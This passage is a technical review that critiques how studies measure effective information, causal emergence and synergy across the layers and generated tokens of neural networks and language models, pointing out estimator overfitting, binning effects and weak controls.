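The names of the measures fit the other two rows less well. The XOR layer has 1 bit of degeneracy although it loses no information. The doubling layer has a negative $\phi_{\text{feedforward}}$, which Marrow and colleagues take as a sign of mostly noisy joint effects, but it has no noise and no joint effects. The value is negative because the sum over pairs counts the same bit twice. A layer whose units duplicate one another will score low for this reason alone.

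Marrow and colleagues plotted the sensitivity and degeneracy of each layer in the trained networks on what they call the causal plane. The MNIST layers moved further apart than the Iris layers. In many runs, sensitivity rose before degeneracy, particularly in the hidden and output layers. An MNIST network with five hidden layers was just as accurate as the original, but its hidden layers barely moved, whereas a network with one hidden layer moved a good deal. $\phi_{\text{feedforward}}$ was higher for MNIST than for Iris. They attribute this to the harder task, but the MNIST network also has wider layers, and with one architecture per task the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

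### What the bins contribute

The calculation needs bins because the layers are deterministic and their activations are continuous. If a unit passes on its input exactly, its output reveals every decimal place of the input, which is an unlimited amount of information. Sorting both values into $b$ equal bins leaves $\log_2 b$ bits, or 3 bits with 8 bins and 6 bits with 64.

Marrow and colleagues found that changing the number of bins between 8, 16, 32 and 64 changed the height of the curves for a single connection but not their shape. They answer the objection that mutual information in a deterministic system is infinite by noting that this assumes infinitely many bins. The reply is correct, but it means that the size of EI depends partly on the bins.

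The number of bins also affects the quantities differently. In a test on a layer of 30 units feeding another 30, the preprint's supplement reports that $EI_{\text{parts}}$ settled at about the same value for any sufficiently large number of bins. The likely reason is that the other 29 inputs act as noise on each connection, which keeps its information finite. EI and sensitivity have no such noise.

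In a fully connected layer with six inputs and six outputs, if the bins are already narrow, doubling the number of bins adds about 6 bits to EI, one for each output, and about 36 bits to sensitivity, one for each connection. $EI_{\text{parts}}$ hardly changes, so degeneracy rises by about 30 bits and $\phi_{\text{feedforward}}$ by about 6. A layer's position on the causal plane, and even the sign of its $\phi_{\text{feedforward}}$, can therefore depend on how many bins the analyst picked.

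Finer bins and wider layers also need more samples. Six units with 8 bins each have 262,144 joint states, so 10 million samples give an average of about 38 per state. The supplement shows EI levelling off by that point for layers up to six units wide. But the MNIST network's input layer has 25 units. Even with two bins per unit, it has 33.6 million joint states, more than the number of samples, and with eight bins practically no state would appear twice. Each sampled input state would then have one observed output, and a direct count would give the output's entropy as the EI, regardless of how much information the layer transmits. If Marrow and colleagues counted states there as they did in the narrower layers, their EI estimate for the first MNIST layer is doubtful.

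### Gaussian noise instead of bins

*Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) avoids counting altogether. It treats a network's output as the centre of a Gaussian distribution, as if each output $i$ carried a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. For $n$ inputs drawn evenly between $-L$ and $L$, and the same number of outputs, the formula is

$$EI\approx n\ln(2L)+\mathbb{E}\big[\ln|\det D(x)|\big]-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma_i^2)$$

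where $D(x)$ is the matrix that gives the response of each output to a small change in each input. EI rises with the range of the inputs and with how much the network stretches differences between them, and it falls with the error. Halving every $\sigma_i$ adds 0.69 nats per output, so EI still becomes infinite as the error goes to zero. The analyst now chooses a noise level instead of a number of bins.

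Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, estimate the noise level from data. They train networks to predict the next state of a system, such as a simulated flock or a scanned brain, and set $\sigma_i^2$ to the network's mean squared error on output $i$. Effective information (EI) calculated this way grows with the number of variables, $n$, which would always favour the larger model, so they divide it by $n$ to get dimension-averaged EI. They then subtract the micro average from the macro average, which cancels the arbitrary range $L$.

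Averaging EI across units makes it easier for a macro description to score higher than the micro description. Suppose two independent units each pass on an input between −10 and 10, one with an error of 0.1 and the other with an error of 1. Their EIs are 3.88 and 1.58 nats, an average of 2.73. A macro description that drops the noisier unit has an average of 3.88, so it shows 1.15 nats of causal emergence even though total EI falls from 5.46 to 3.88 nats. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems*, give a formula for the largest possible gain in linear systems, and that gain is positive whenever some directions transmit better than others. Yang and colleagues limit this effect by requiring the macro description to predict the next micro-state to within a set error.

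The method is hard to apply to the layers of a classifier. A model that predicts the next state can be checked against the state that followed, but there is no known correct activation to check a hidden unit against. Only the output layer has a measurable error, so researchers would have to make up a noise level for the other layers.

Changes in layer width are another obstacle. Yang and colleagues get all their main results from networks with as many outputs as inputs, and the determinant in the formula exists only for a square matrix. Liu and colleagues use a generalised determinant that leaves out directions with no effect on the output, but they too define it only for systems with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. Each of these directions still adds $\ln L-1.42$ nats to their EI, where $L$ is now the full width of the input range. A layer that goes from 25 units to 6 has at least 19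 such directions around any given input.

### How far depth resembles time

EI can be applied across layers as well as across time steps, because it needs only a map from inputs to outputs. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, says that the original theory covered logic-gate networks and causal graphs without loops as well as Markov chains, which apply one set of transition probabilities at every step. Yuan and colleagues point out that such causal graphs don't represent time explicitly. A feedforward classifier resembles one of these graphs because it computes each unit only once. The EI of a layer can therefore measure causal influence whether or not depth counts as time.

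Treating the values for successive layers as the history of one system is a problem because the layers share neither weights nor units. The Iris network also makes only three transitions, so it has no long-run behaviour and no lag greater than three is possible.

The EIs of successive layers do not determine the EI of the whole network. Suppose one layer turns two bits $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(x_1,x_1)$, and the next computes the XOR of its two inputs. Each layer has an EI of 1 bit, but together they always output 0, so the EI of the whole network is 0. The second layer's EI does not reflect this because measuring it replaces the two identical bits from the first layer with independent ones.

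The same thing happens in the Iris network. Its first hidden layer has five units but only four inputs, so the activations it can produce form a four-dimensional surface inside a five-dimensional cube. Independent random activations almost never fall on that surface, so the EI of the next layer describes its response to states that the network would practically never produce. Marrow and colleagues see random activations as an advantage because they sample a layer's responses without favouring any dataset. That is a good reason to randomise the pixels, which could take any values, but a weaker reason to randomise hidden layers, because the layers before them determine their possible states.

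### Comparing scales across a layer

Marrow and colleagues measure EI at only one scale and do not test for causal emergence. Such a test would require grouping states, and the choice of grouping is less constrained across layers than across time steps. In Hoel's theory, as *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes it, one grouping of the states fixes the coarse version of the transition rule, because the same states appear before and after each step. Two layers have different states, so each needs its own grouping.

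Even in the XOR layer, the macro EI depends on how we group the states of each layer. If we group both layers by parity, the macro EI is 0, because knowing the first layer's parity doesn't help predict the second layer's. If we group the first layer by parity and the second by the value of its first unit, the macro EI is 1 bit.

Separate groupings also make causal emergence easy to find. Suppose a unit switches on only when both of its input bits are on, so three of the four input states leave it off. Merging those three and leaving the output alone raises the EI from 0.81 bits to 1 bit, the same gain as in the four-state system from Yuan and colleagues. Hoel rejects groupings that misdescribe the underlying dynamics, but this one would pass because the merged inputs all have the same effect.

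For any deterministic layer with a finite number of states, merging all the inputs that lead to the same output makes the macro rule one-to-one and gives it the highest EI that the number of possible outputs allows. The micro EI is lower unless random inputs make all those outputs equally likely. Causal emergence between two layers would then mean little more than that some outputs are more common than others. Merging inputs does not always have this effect in a system that changes over time, because it also merges the outputs.

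Hoel's revised theory divides EI by $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of states, to make scales of different sizes comparable. In the example, the micro description has four input states and two output states. The gain is 0.59 if $n$ is the number of input states and 0.19 if it is the number of output states. In the theory's Markov chains, the input and output states are the same, so $n$ is unambiguous.

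### Larger networks

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have computed EI, or causal emergence in Hoel's sense, between the layers of a larger network. Hoel mentions deep networks only as a future application. One obvious obstacle is the number of states to count, since a layer of 100 units has more than $10^{30}$ joint states even with two bins per unit.

Recent work has used other measures. *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information* measures the information that each layer of an image network carries about the input and the correct label, rather than the influence of one layer on the next. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses Ψ.

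The closest match is *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), which studies a 24-layer language model where each layer processes each token with a few of its expert sub-networks. The paper estimates the mutual information between different layers' choices of experts. Layers 1 to 7 shared a lot of information with one another, while those around layer 11 shared less with both earlier and later layers. These estimates are not EI because they come from ordinary text, with no layer set at random. Two layers can make related choices because both respond to the same token, so mutual information alone does not measure how much one layer's choice affects the other's.

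## Layer depth as time in language models

*Quantifying Emergence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure of emergence on the mutual information between successive layers of a language model as it reads ordinary text. The paper treats the text's passage through the layers as a Markov process in which each layer is one time step. Single tokens are the micro level and the whole sequence is the macro level.

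### The definition

At every layer $l$, each token position has its own vector of activations. The macro variable is the vector at the last position, because attention lets that position draw on all the earlier tokens. A micro variable is the vector of a token with nothing before it. To obtain one for each token, Chen and colleagues delete everything that precedes the token and run the model again. For the phrase "large language model", the macro variable is the vector at "model" in the full phrase. The micro variables are "large" in the full phrase, "language" in "language model", and "model" on its own. For $T$ tokens, the strength of emergence is

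$$E(l)=I(h^{\text{macro}}_{l};h^{\text{macro}}_{l+1})-\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}I(h^{\text{micro},t}_{l};h^{\text{micro},t}_{l+1})$$

Chen and colleagues take a positive $E$ to mean that the layer reduces entropy more for the sequence than for its tokens taken alone.

The paper draws on the work of Rosas and colleagues, but its measure $E$ differs from their Ψ. Ψ subtracts everything that each part reveals about the macro-variable's future, whereas $E$ subtracts the average of what isolated tokens reveal about their own futures. Suppose two tokens each carry one random bit. An early layer copies the first bit into the second position, and every later layer copies what it receives. The last position then passes on 2 bits per layer and an isolated token passes on 1, so $E$ is 1 bit. With $T$ such tokens, $E$ is $T-1$ bits, although the later layers compute nothing. If the token positions are the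 parts, Ψ can never be positive here, because the last position is itself one of the parts, so what it reveals about its own future is subtracted in full.

Chen and colleagues illustrate their definition with tokens whose parity stays the same from layer to layer while the individual tokens vary at random, which gives $E=1$. But the macro variable in that example is the parity of all the tokens, whereas in their experiments it is the vector at one position.

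### The estimates

Activation vectors have too many dimensions for counting, so Chen and colleagues train a small neural network $f$ to tell real pairs of vectors, from the same text at successive layers, from mismatched pairs. The estimate rests on the identity

$$I(X;Y)=\sup_f\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[e^{f}]\Big)$$

where sup means the highest value that any $f$ can reach. The result is in nats, which they convert to bits. They applied it to GPT2-large, GPT2-XL, Gemma and OpenLlama, which have between 0.8 and 3 billion weights.

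The first test used lists of four countries, such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia,". With 25 possible countries and no repeats, there are 303,600 such lists. Because the weights are fixed, the input determines every activation, so the true amount of information two layers share cannot exceed the entropy of the inputs. The table compares this limit with the estimates at each country name, averaged over layers (all values in bits).

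| Countries read | Ceiling | GPT2-large | GPT2-XL | Gemma | OpenLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.64 | 4.69 |
| 2 | 9.23 | 9.44 | 9.46 | 9.44 | 9.47 |
| 3 | 13.75 | 15.09 | 15.32 | 15.27 | 15.29 |
| 4 | 18.21 | 27.59 | 28.44 | 44.08 | 52.28 |

Chen and colleagues label these values as emergence, but the values must be the first term of the formula alone, because at the first token the macro and micro variables are the same vector and $E$ would be 0.

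For one and two countries, the estimates are close to the entropy of the list. A model would produce this pattern if each layer only passed on a record of the words so far. That would also explain why the paper finds that the estimate hardly changes from a country to the comma after it, since a comma that always appears adds no entropy. It would explain, too, why cutting the number of possible countries from 25 to 15 lowers the first value from 4.69 to 3.26 bits, because the input is less varied. The match is not exact, though. For a list drawn from 16 animals, the first value is 2.83 bits, well below the 4 bits of entropy in the choice of animal.

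The values for four countries are impossible because they exceed the ceiling by 9 to 34 bits. They are also the only values in the table that clearly differ between models. This test therefore does not support the paper's conclusion that larger models show more emergence.

The likely cause is overfitting. As printed, the algorithm shuffles the vectors once to make mismatched pairs, trains and scores $f$ on the same data, and keeps the highest score from 10,000 rounds. With one country, about one mismatched pair in 25 is identical to a real pair, which limits how well $f$ can separate them. With four countries, every list is unique and almost no mismatched pair is identical to a real one. $f$ can then memorise which pairs are real, and the estimate can keep rising for as long as training continues.

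Chen and colleagues also took 300,000 eight-token openings from each of two collections of questions and answers, OpenOrca and OpenHermes. For GPT2-XL on OpenOrca, the mutual information rose from about 8.4 bits at the first token to about 18 at the eighth. Subtracting the average for isolated tokens, about 10.7 bits, leaves an $E$ of roughly 7 bits. But if 300,000 distinct texts pass through a layer without loss, the estimate is 18.2 bits regardless of their content, so the levelling-off near 18 may come from the sample size.

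They then used GPT2-XL to process answers written by people and by larger models. At the last token listed, the values were 19.4 for human text, 39.2 for GPT-4 and 45.3 for Claude 3 Opus. They attribute the gap to the larger models' preference for probable tokens, and propose the method as a way to estimate emergence in closed models that takes little compute. But more predictable text has less entropy, which should lower the mutual information. The activations also come from GPT2-XL, so they can at most provide information about the text.

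The measure also fails to track performance. As the lists grew from four items to six, the average reported strength rose from 27 to 82, while the share of GPT2-XL's continuations that were valid new countries fell from 88% to 22%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the measure's growing variance is a sign of hallucination, but the overfitting described above would also make the estimates vary more as lists get longer.

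### From "emergence" to "semantic emergence"

The published version, *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), makes a narrower claim than the preprint, which began from emergence as the "intelligent" behaviour of large models. The published abstract names the measure Information Emergence and presents it as a test of how well a model extracts semantics, defined as meaningful information abstracted from a sequence of tokens. Both abstracts describe the same comparison between the entropy reduction of a sequence and that of its tokens. Only the preprint's abstract offers a new way to interpret hallucinations and a way to assess closed models through small ones.

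Even the narrower claim is hard to accept, because mutual information cannot distinguish a model that understands a sentence from one that only stores its words. For example, mutual information grows with every name in a random list of countries, though the list has no meaning beyond those names.

### Tokens as parts

In the country lists, the estimates grow with the number of tokens but hardly change with depth. In GPT2-XL's results for animals, the value at the first token is 2.83 or 2.84 bits at all 11 transitions between layers, and at the third token it stays between 6.88 and 6.90 bits. Chen and colleagues say GPT2-XL has 12 layers, but the released model has 48, so it is unclear which layers they measured. They average over the layers and plot emergence against token position.

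In this analysis each new token adds a part to the system, so such a plot does not show a development over time, although it looks like one. The value at the second token describes a system of two parts, and the value at the eighth describes a system of eight, with both systems followed through the same layers. Tokens can serve as time steps only in a different analysis, which compares the state at one token with the state at the next.

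### Which states form a Markov chain

Chen and colleagues leave out normalisation, residual connections and the feedforward part of each layer when they state their Markov hypothesis, but they did not need to. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the standard design, in which attention draws on the current and earlier positions and the feedforward part works on each position separately. Even with every component included, the vectors at all positions in one layer therefore determine the vectors at the next. The same is true of any opening stretch of the text, because no position draws on later ones.

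The states of a single position after the first do not form a Markov chain across layers. Suppose the first position holds a random bit at every layer. The second position copies the bit at layer 1, erases it at layer 2 and copies it again at layer 3. Its state at layer 2 gives no information about its state at layer 3, but its state at layer 1 gives a full bit. This cannot happen in a Markov chain, where an earlier state never predicts better than the present one. Mutual information measured only at the last position misses whatever attention brings in from other positions during the step. Tokens with nothing before them do not have this problem, so Chen and colleagues' micro variables are Markov, but their macro variable is not.

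### The residual stream as a shared state

"The same variable later" has a clearer meaning in a transformer than in a plain classifier, because each layer adds its output, $f_l(h_l)$, to the residual stream $h$:

$$h_{l+1}=h_l+f_l(h_l)$$

*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) measured how well individual coordinates persist across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 coordinates. Fernando and Guitchounts ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model and recorded the last token's vector before and after each attention step. For most coordinates, the correlation between a coordinate's successive recorded values was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and correlations rose with depth.

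They found this surprising because nothing in the architecture singles out these coordinates over a rotated set. The addition is enough to explain it. If a layer adds a change unrelated to the coordinate's current value, the correlation is still 0.8 when the variance of the change is 56% of the coordinate's own. For Gaussian variables, a correlation of 0.8 means 0.51 nats of self-prediction. Two unrelated coordinates would then have 1.02 nats of persistent synergy under MMI, for the reason given in the two-weight example. Sharing coordinates across layers makes ΦID easier to interpret, but it also produces the copying that inflates its values.

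Fernando and Guitchounts also reported that the mutual information between a coordinate and its next value fell sharply in the early layers while the correlation rose. They suggest that the model spreads information over more dimensions. A simpler explanation may be that their printed formula sums probability densities without multiplying each by the area it covers. Densities shrink as activations grow, and the activations grew over the same layers, so the sum can fall even if the relation between the layers stays the same.

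Predictability between layers can be high even when the layers do little. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites findings that a linear map relates adjacent layers almost perfectly and that many layers can be removed with little loss.

### A rule that changes with depth

Each layer's update resembles Euler's method, which approximates continuous motion by adding small steps. Several groups therefore describe a forward pass as a trajectory. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) uses a continuous version in which the parameters of the motion vary with depth.

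*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) shows how much the rule changes across layers in trained models. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, Fernando and Guitchounts computed the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input vector affects its output vector. In Llama, early layers mostly rotate such changes into new directions, while late layers increasingly pass them on unchanged. An estimate that pools early and late layers would therefore mix quite different rules.

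Multiplying the Jacobians gives the effect of a change over many layers. In Llama, a change came through in an effective number of about 436 directions for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole stack. Training creates most of this narrowing. In OLMo, the whole-stack figure fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it. Depth studies that compare only neighbouring layers would not detect this narrowing, so the lag matters here too.

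The effective number drops when a few directions grow much more than the rest, but in a network without noise, small differences still carry information. A value of 6.7 therefore does not mean that all other information disappears. The calculation also runs one token's vector through each layer with no other positions present, so the Jacobians omit how a change in that vector would, in normal use, alter which earlier positions it draws on.

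### What interventions add

Measures of the path through the layers have had mixed success. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) reports that no measure of motion chosen in advance worked across models and datasets, although a trained classifier could use the path to tell valid reasoning from invalid. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) finds that the motion from layer to layer "under-determines the computation".

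Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, changed activations at each layer to find out at which layers they affect the answer. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B completed 144 prompts of the form "Four months from January is". In one intervention, they shifted the vector at the starting month or the interval towards the average vector for another value. In the other, they shifted the vector at the last token towards the average for prompts with a different predicted answer. They measured how far each intervention moved the model's preference towards the new answer.

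Changes to the input tokens worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changes to the last token in the final third. Tasks with weekdays and clock times showed the same pattern, and the layer at which the two effects crossed differed between tasks by no more than 2.5% of the model's depth.

Mutual information between neighbouring layers would probably miss this switch. The residual stream can keep copying the starting month at its own position long after the needed information has reached the last token. The month then remains easy to read from the activations there, but changing it no longer affects the answer. Distinguishing information the model still uses from information it only carries forward requires an intervention.

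Part of the pattern follows from the design, because every prompt ends with the word "is", whose vector is the same in all prompts until attention brings in the month and the interval. In the earliest layers, the averages for different answers barely differ, so the resulting shifts are too small to have an effect. The switch also marks a move from one token position to another, which is another reason not to treat a single position as the whole system.

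Haim and McNamee next separated the direction of a vector from its length. On Wikipedia text, the angle between two vectors began to correlate with the similarity of the models' predictions in the late layers, but ordinary distance did not consistently do so. To test whether direction affects the answer, they gave the last token's vector the average direction for another answer and kept its length. This changed the preferred answer in the late layers, whereas changing only the length had almost no effect.

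At the input tokens, neither change had much effect, even in the early layers where the original shift had worked. The two interventions are not quite comparable, because the original added a difference to the existing vector, while the directional one replaced the vector's whole direction, including anything else it encoded about the context.

The study intervenes by switching one position between a few chosen values and recording the effect on the final answer. This locates causal influence along the layers, but it does not measure emergence there, despite the "emergent" in the study's title. The study does not measure EI or test whether a whole predicts anything that its parts do not.

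## Generated tokens as time

A language model runs the same heads with the same weights at every token it generates, which removes two of the difficulties with using depth as time. A head in layer 12 is the same component from one token to the next, so the names of the ΦID terms make sense, and the network follows one update rule throughout. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used generated tokens as time steps and concluded that language models develop a "synergistic core" in their middle layers, much like one in the human brain.

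### From prompts to a ranking of heads

The procedure comes from brain research. In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, Andrea Luppi and colleagues decomposed the information that pairs of brain regions carry. They found redundancy mainly in regions that handle sensation and movement, and synergy mainly in networks that support complex thought. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues replaced brain regions with attention heads and successive brain images with tokens.

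They gave each model short prompts from six categories: correcting grammar, labelling parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, imaginative writing and emotional understanding. Each category has ten prompts. The model generated 100 tokens in response, and at each token $t$ they recorded one number for each head $h$:

$$a(h,t)=\Big\|\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{s}\,v_s\Big\|_2$$

Here $v_s$ is a vector the head has stored for token $s$. The weights $\alpha_s$ are positive, add up to 1 and measure the head's attention to each token. The double bars stand for the L2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector. This gives a series of 100 lengths for each head.

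They then applied ΦID with a lag of one token to every pair of heads, which is almost 500,000 pairs in a model with 1,000 heads. They kept two of the 16 terms, persistent synergy and persistent redundancy. Persistent redundancy is information that each head holds on its own, both now and later. They ranked the heads by synergy and again by redundancy, took the difference between the two ranks, and averaged it over the heads in each layer.

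Ranks are relative, so some heads come top even in a network with hardly any synergy. A head can also score well because its redundancy is low. The evidence for a core is therefore the location of the high-ranking heads. Riedl and Rosas add that the analysis covers only synergy between two heads at a time. If three heads jointly preserved a parity while every pair varied at random, all three pairs would score zero.

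The sources disagree about which redundancy rule the study used. The methods section gives an older formula, which takes the smaller contribution separately for each value of the target, whereas Riedl and Rosas report that the study used MMI. Rosas worked on both papers, so MMI is probably right. In the earlier example of idle units, each of two independent bits gives one bit of information about every possible joint future, so either rule would wrongly count that bit as shared.

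A vector's length also leaves out its direction. A head that switches between two opposite vectors of equal length could pass important information to later layers, but its series would be flat. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using only the length is a simplification. There is some reason to worry about it, because Haim and McNamee found that the answer in late layers depended on direction and hardly on length, although they changed the whole residual stream and not the output of single heads.

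### The middle-layer pattern

In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, synergy ranks peaked in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated in the early and late ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite when they analyzed its experts instead of attention heads. This is evidence that the pattern does not depend on some peculiarity of attention. The individual values are harder to interpret for experts. The model uses only a few experts for each token, so if the analysis counts an unused expert as zero, each expert's series is mostly zeros with occasional bursts. This is far from the Gaussian case, in which MMI is best justified.

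To see when the pattern appears, they analysed copies of Pythia-1B that its developers had saved throughout training. The middle-layer peak was absent early on and formed as training continued, so a transformer's design does not produce it by itself. Each measurement still uses tokens as time, and the training steps only put the measurements in order.

If each saved copy of Pythia wrote its own text, the text changed along with the model, so a change in synergy over training does not show that the relations between heads changed. An untrained model writes nearly random tokens, while a trained one stays on a subject for several sentences. This difference in the text could change synergy by itself. In the copying network from the earlier example, synergy across tokens rose and fell with how slowly the input changed, although the weights stayed the same. Running all the copies on one fixed set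 of texts would separate the effect of the text from the effect of training.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that heads linked by redundancy form separate modules, whereas the network of synergistic links has short paths between heads. The human brain shows the same contrast. But this similarity may add little to the case. Under MMI, two unrelated heads have a persistent synergy of twice the smaller of their self-predictions, so all heads with persistent activity are strongly linked to each other. They form a dense core without modules even if no heads interact.

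### Damaging and retraining heads

The more important claim is that the synergistic heads drive the model's behaviour. To test it, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ablated heads, which means they switched them off, one after another. They started with the heads that had the highest synergy ranks, or else went in random order. They then measured how far the model's predictions had moved:

$$D=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{x}p(x\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{p(x\mid x_{<t})}{\tilde p(x\mid x_{<t})}$$

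Here $p$ is the probability the intact model gives to the next token $x$, and $\tilde p$ is the probability the damaged model gives to it. $D$ is zero if the two always agree. Both models read the text that the intact one wrote, so an early difference in wording cannot lead to larger ones later. The predictions changed more when synergistic heads were removed first than when heads were removed at random. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also disturbed heads with noise and tested the model on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy dropped most when the noise was applied to synergistic heads.

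Finally, they retrained parts of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model built for mathematics. Some runs adjusted only the synergistic core, others only the redundant heads, and others only a random subset of heads. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem several times and training favours its better attempts, adjusting the synergistic core produced the largest gain. Measured by Hedges' $g$, its advantage was about 1.4 over the random subset and 5.0 over the redundant heads. With supervised training, in which the model learns from given solutions, the choice of heads made no difference.

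Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups, so it can be large even when the model solved only a few more problems, if the runs are all alike. With five runs per group, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 2.8 for the comparison with random heads and about 2.5 to 7.5 for the comparison with redundant heads. The advantage over redundant heads is therefore fairly secure, but the advantage over random heads is borderline. For each run, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reported the best of six MATH scores taken at different points in training, which raises all the averages, especially where scores fluctuate most.

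If the experiments stopped here, my main doubt would be about the controls, because synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, redundant heads are mostly in the outer layers, and random heads are spread across all of them.

 

Any ranking that puts heads from the middle layers near the top might therefore pass these tests. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores each head by its Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the groups of heads it could join. On 500 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the most influential heads in the 22-layer model TinyLlama were in layers 8 to 16. A fairer control would compare synergistic heads with less synergistic ones from the same layers.

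Other research, in contrast, found that models can lose many of their middle layers with little harm. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that those tests did not require a model to integrate much information, whereas mathematics does. Their MATH results fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if middle layers mattered for mathematics for some reason unrelated to synergy.

Ablation shows that the chosen heads matter to the output, but it cannot show that tokens are the right time axis, because the heads stay off at every token and the comparison ignores token order. Showing that would require a ranking based on token order to find important heads better than a ranking that ignores it, such as one based on distance from the middle layer.

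### A second study with the same clock

Zhang and colleagues use the same head norms and the same time steps. In the current version of their paper, they compute ΦID using the public code, with a lag of one, a Gaussian estimator and MMI. A head's final score is its average persistent synergy minus its average persistent redundancy.

Zhang and colleagues report that high-scoring heads concentrate away from the outermost layers, but the pattern varies by model. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the high-scoring heads are in the early to middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, high- and low-scoring heads alternate through the intermediate layers, and in Gemma 3 12B the pattern is broad and noisy. They attribute the differences to depth, architecture and training. That may be right, but nearly all of a model's layers are interior, so a hypothesis that requires only an "interior" stage is easy to satisfy.

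Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues left out the feedforward parts of the layers, which hold a large share of a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues also built separate series from the norms of each layer's feedforward output and its combined attention and feedforward output. The combined series usually gave a clearer middle region.

Removing the highest-scoring heads first lowered accuracy on GSM8K faster than removing the lowest-scoring heads first, and usually faster than removing heads at random. Zhang and colleagues left the first and last layers out of this test, which removes the most obvious way for a head's position to affect the result. But they did not match the heads by layer, so position could still have some effect.

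Their best evidence about the middle layers does not depend on token time. They built word sequences that follow the same pattern with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a simple classifier to recognise the patterns from a layer's output with one vocabulary, then tested it on the other. The patterns were easiest to recognise in internal layers. This suggests that those layers represent relations between words and not only the words themselves, but it does not show whether two heads jointly predict their own future.

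The study is only a partly independent replication. Its questions, feedforward series and classifier tests are new, but its ΦID analysis uses the same kind of series, the same lag and the same redundancy rule, on models from three of the same families. If the middle-layer peak comes from the method, Zhang and colleagues would have found it too.

### The stored context

Each head in a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token. At a new token, the head compares a third vector, the query, with all the keys to set its attention weights, then sums the values using those weights. The model's state is therefore all the stored keys and values together with the newest token, and it grows at every step. When the model's parameters are fixed, the text so far determines the whole state. The norms of two heads are a very small part of this state, so there is no reason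 to expect the pair to be Markovian.

Suppose a head in layer 12 produces an output at one token. This output enters the residual stream and affects the rest of layer 12 and the layers above. The layers above store keys and values that depend on it, and they can read these at later tokens. But the heads in layer 12 compute their keys and values from the stream before their own outputs are added to it. So the head's output never enters the keys and values stored by any head in layer 12 or below.

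If the text is fixed, a head therefore cannot influence its own activity at the next token. If the model is generating the text, the head can do so only by helping to determine the next token, which is then processed from the first layer up. When a head's norm is similar from token to token, this is mostly because similar contexts produce similar outputs, not because the head has retained information. Its norm at one token can predict its norm at the next, but "storage" is the wrong word for this. It is also the wrong word for persistent synergy between two heads in one layer, since their joint state has no direct path to their next joint state.

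This also limits what we can learn from the measure $D$ about the token axis. A head can affect its own next value only through the words the model chooses, and in this experiment both models read the same text. The changes in prediction come up through the layers, partly by way of the stored context. When a model writes its own answers to MATH problems, a head can affect its next value through the chosen words, but the accuracy score combines the results of this with all other effects.

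An experimenter could isolate that route by changing two heads at one token and recording the same heads at the next. If the text is held fixed, the change cannot affect heads in the same layer, so any effect on them when the model chooses its own next word comes through that word.

### One token back

An attention head can attend to a token a hundred positions back as easily as to the previous one, so measuring at a lag of one token can miss most of the dependence between present and past. For example, if a poem has exactly ten tokens per line and a head is active only at the end of each line, the head's activity now determines its activity ten tokens later, which gives 0.47 bits of mutual information. At a lag of one token, the mutual information is 0.016 bits, because the only constraint is that two line endings never come in a row.

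Measuring at longer lags would detect such a pattern, but no single lag suits all heads or all texts. One could also predict the next state from several past tokens at once. This needs far more data, and it changes the meaning of the terms, because "the state now" then covers several past tokens.

Another option is to control which earlier tokens the model can read. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) does this with attention masks. It compares the model's predictions with two earlier stretches of text blocked, with either one open, and with both open, in order to decompose the information they give about a later stretch. The lag is then the position of the stretch that the experimenter opens. The method measures information between pieces of text, so it would need some adapting to replace ΦID between heads. Blocking context may also put the model in states it seldom reaches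 in ordinary use.

An intervention by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to the question. They skipped one layer while the model read the prompt, restored it when the model began to write, and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed. Skipping internal layers tended to have the strongest effects. What these layers write while the model reads the prompt therefore affects the model many tokens later, which is causal influence along the token axis. But the experiment skips whole layers, so it does not test whether two heads have a joint effect that neither has alone.

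### Heads that act one after another

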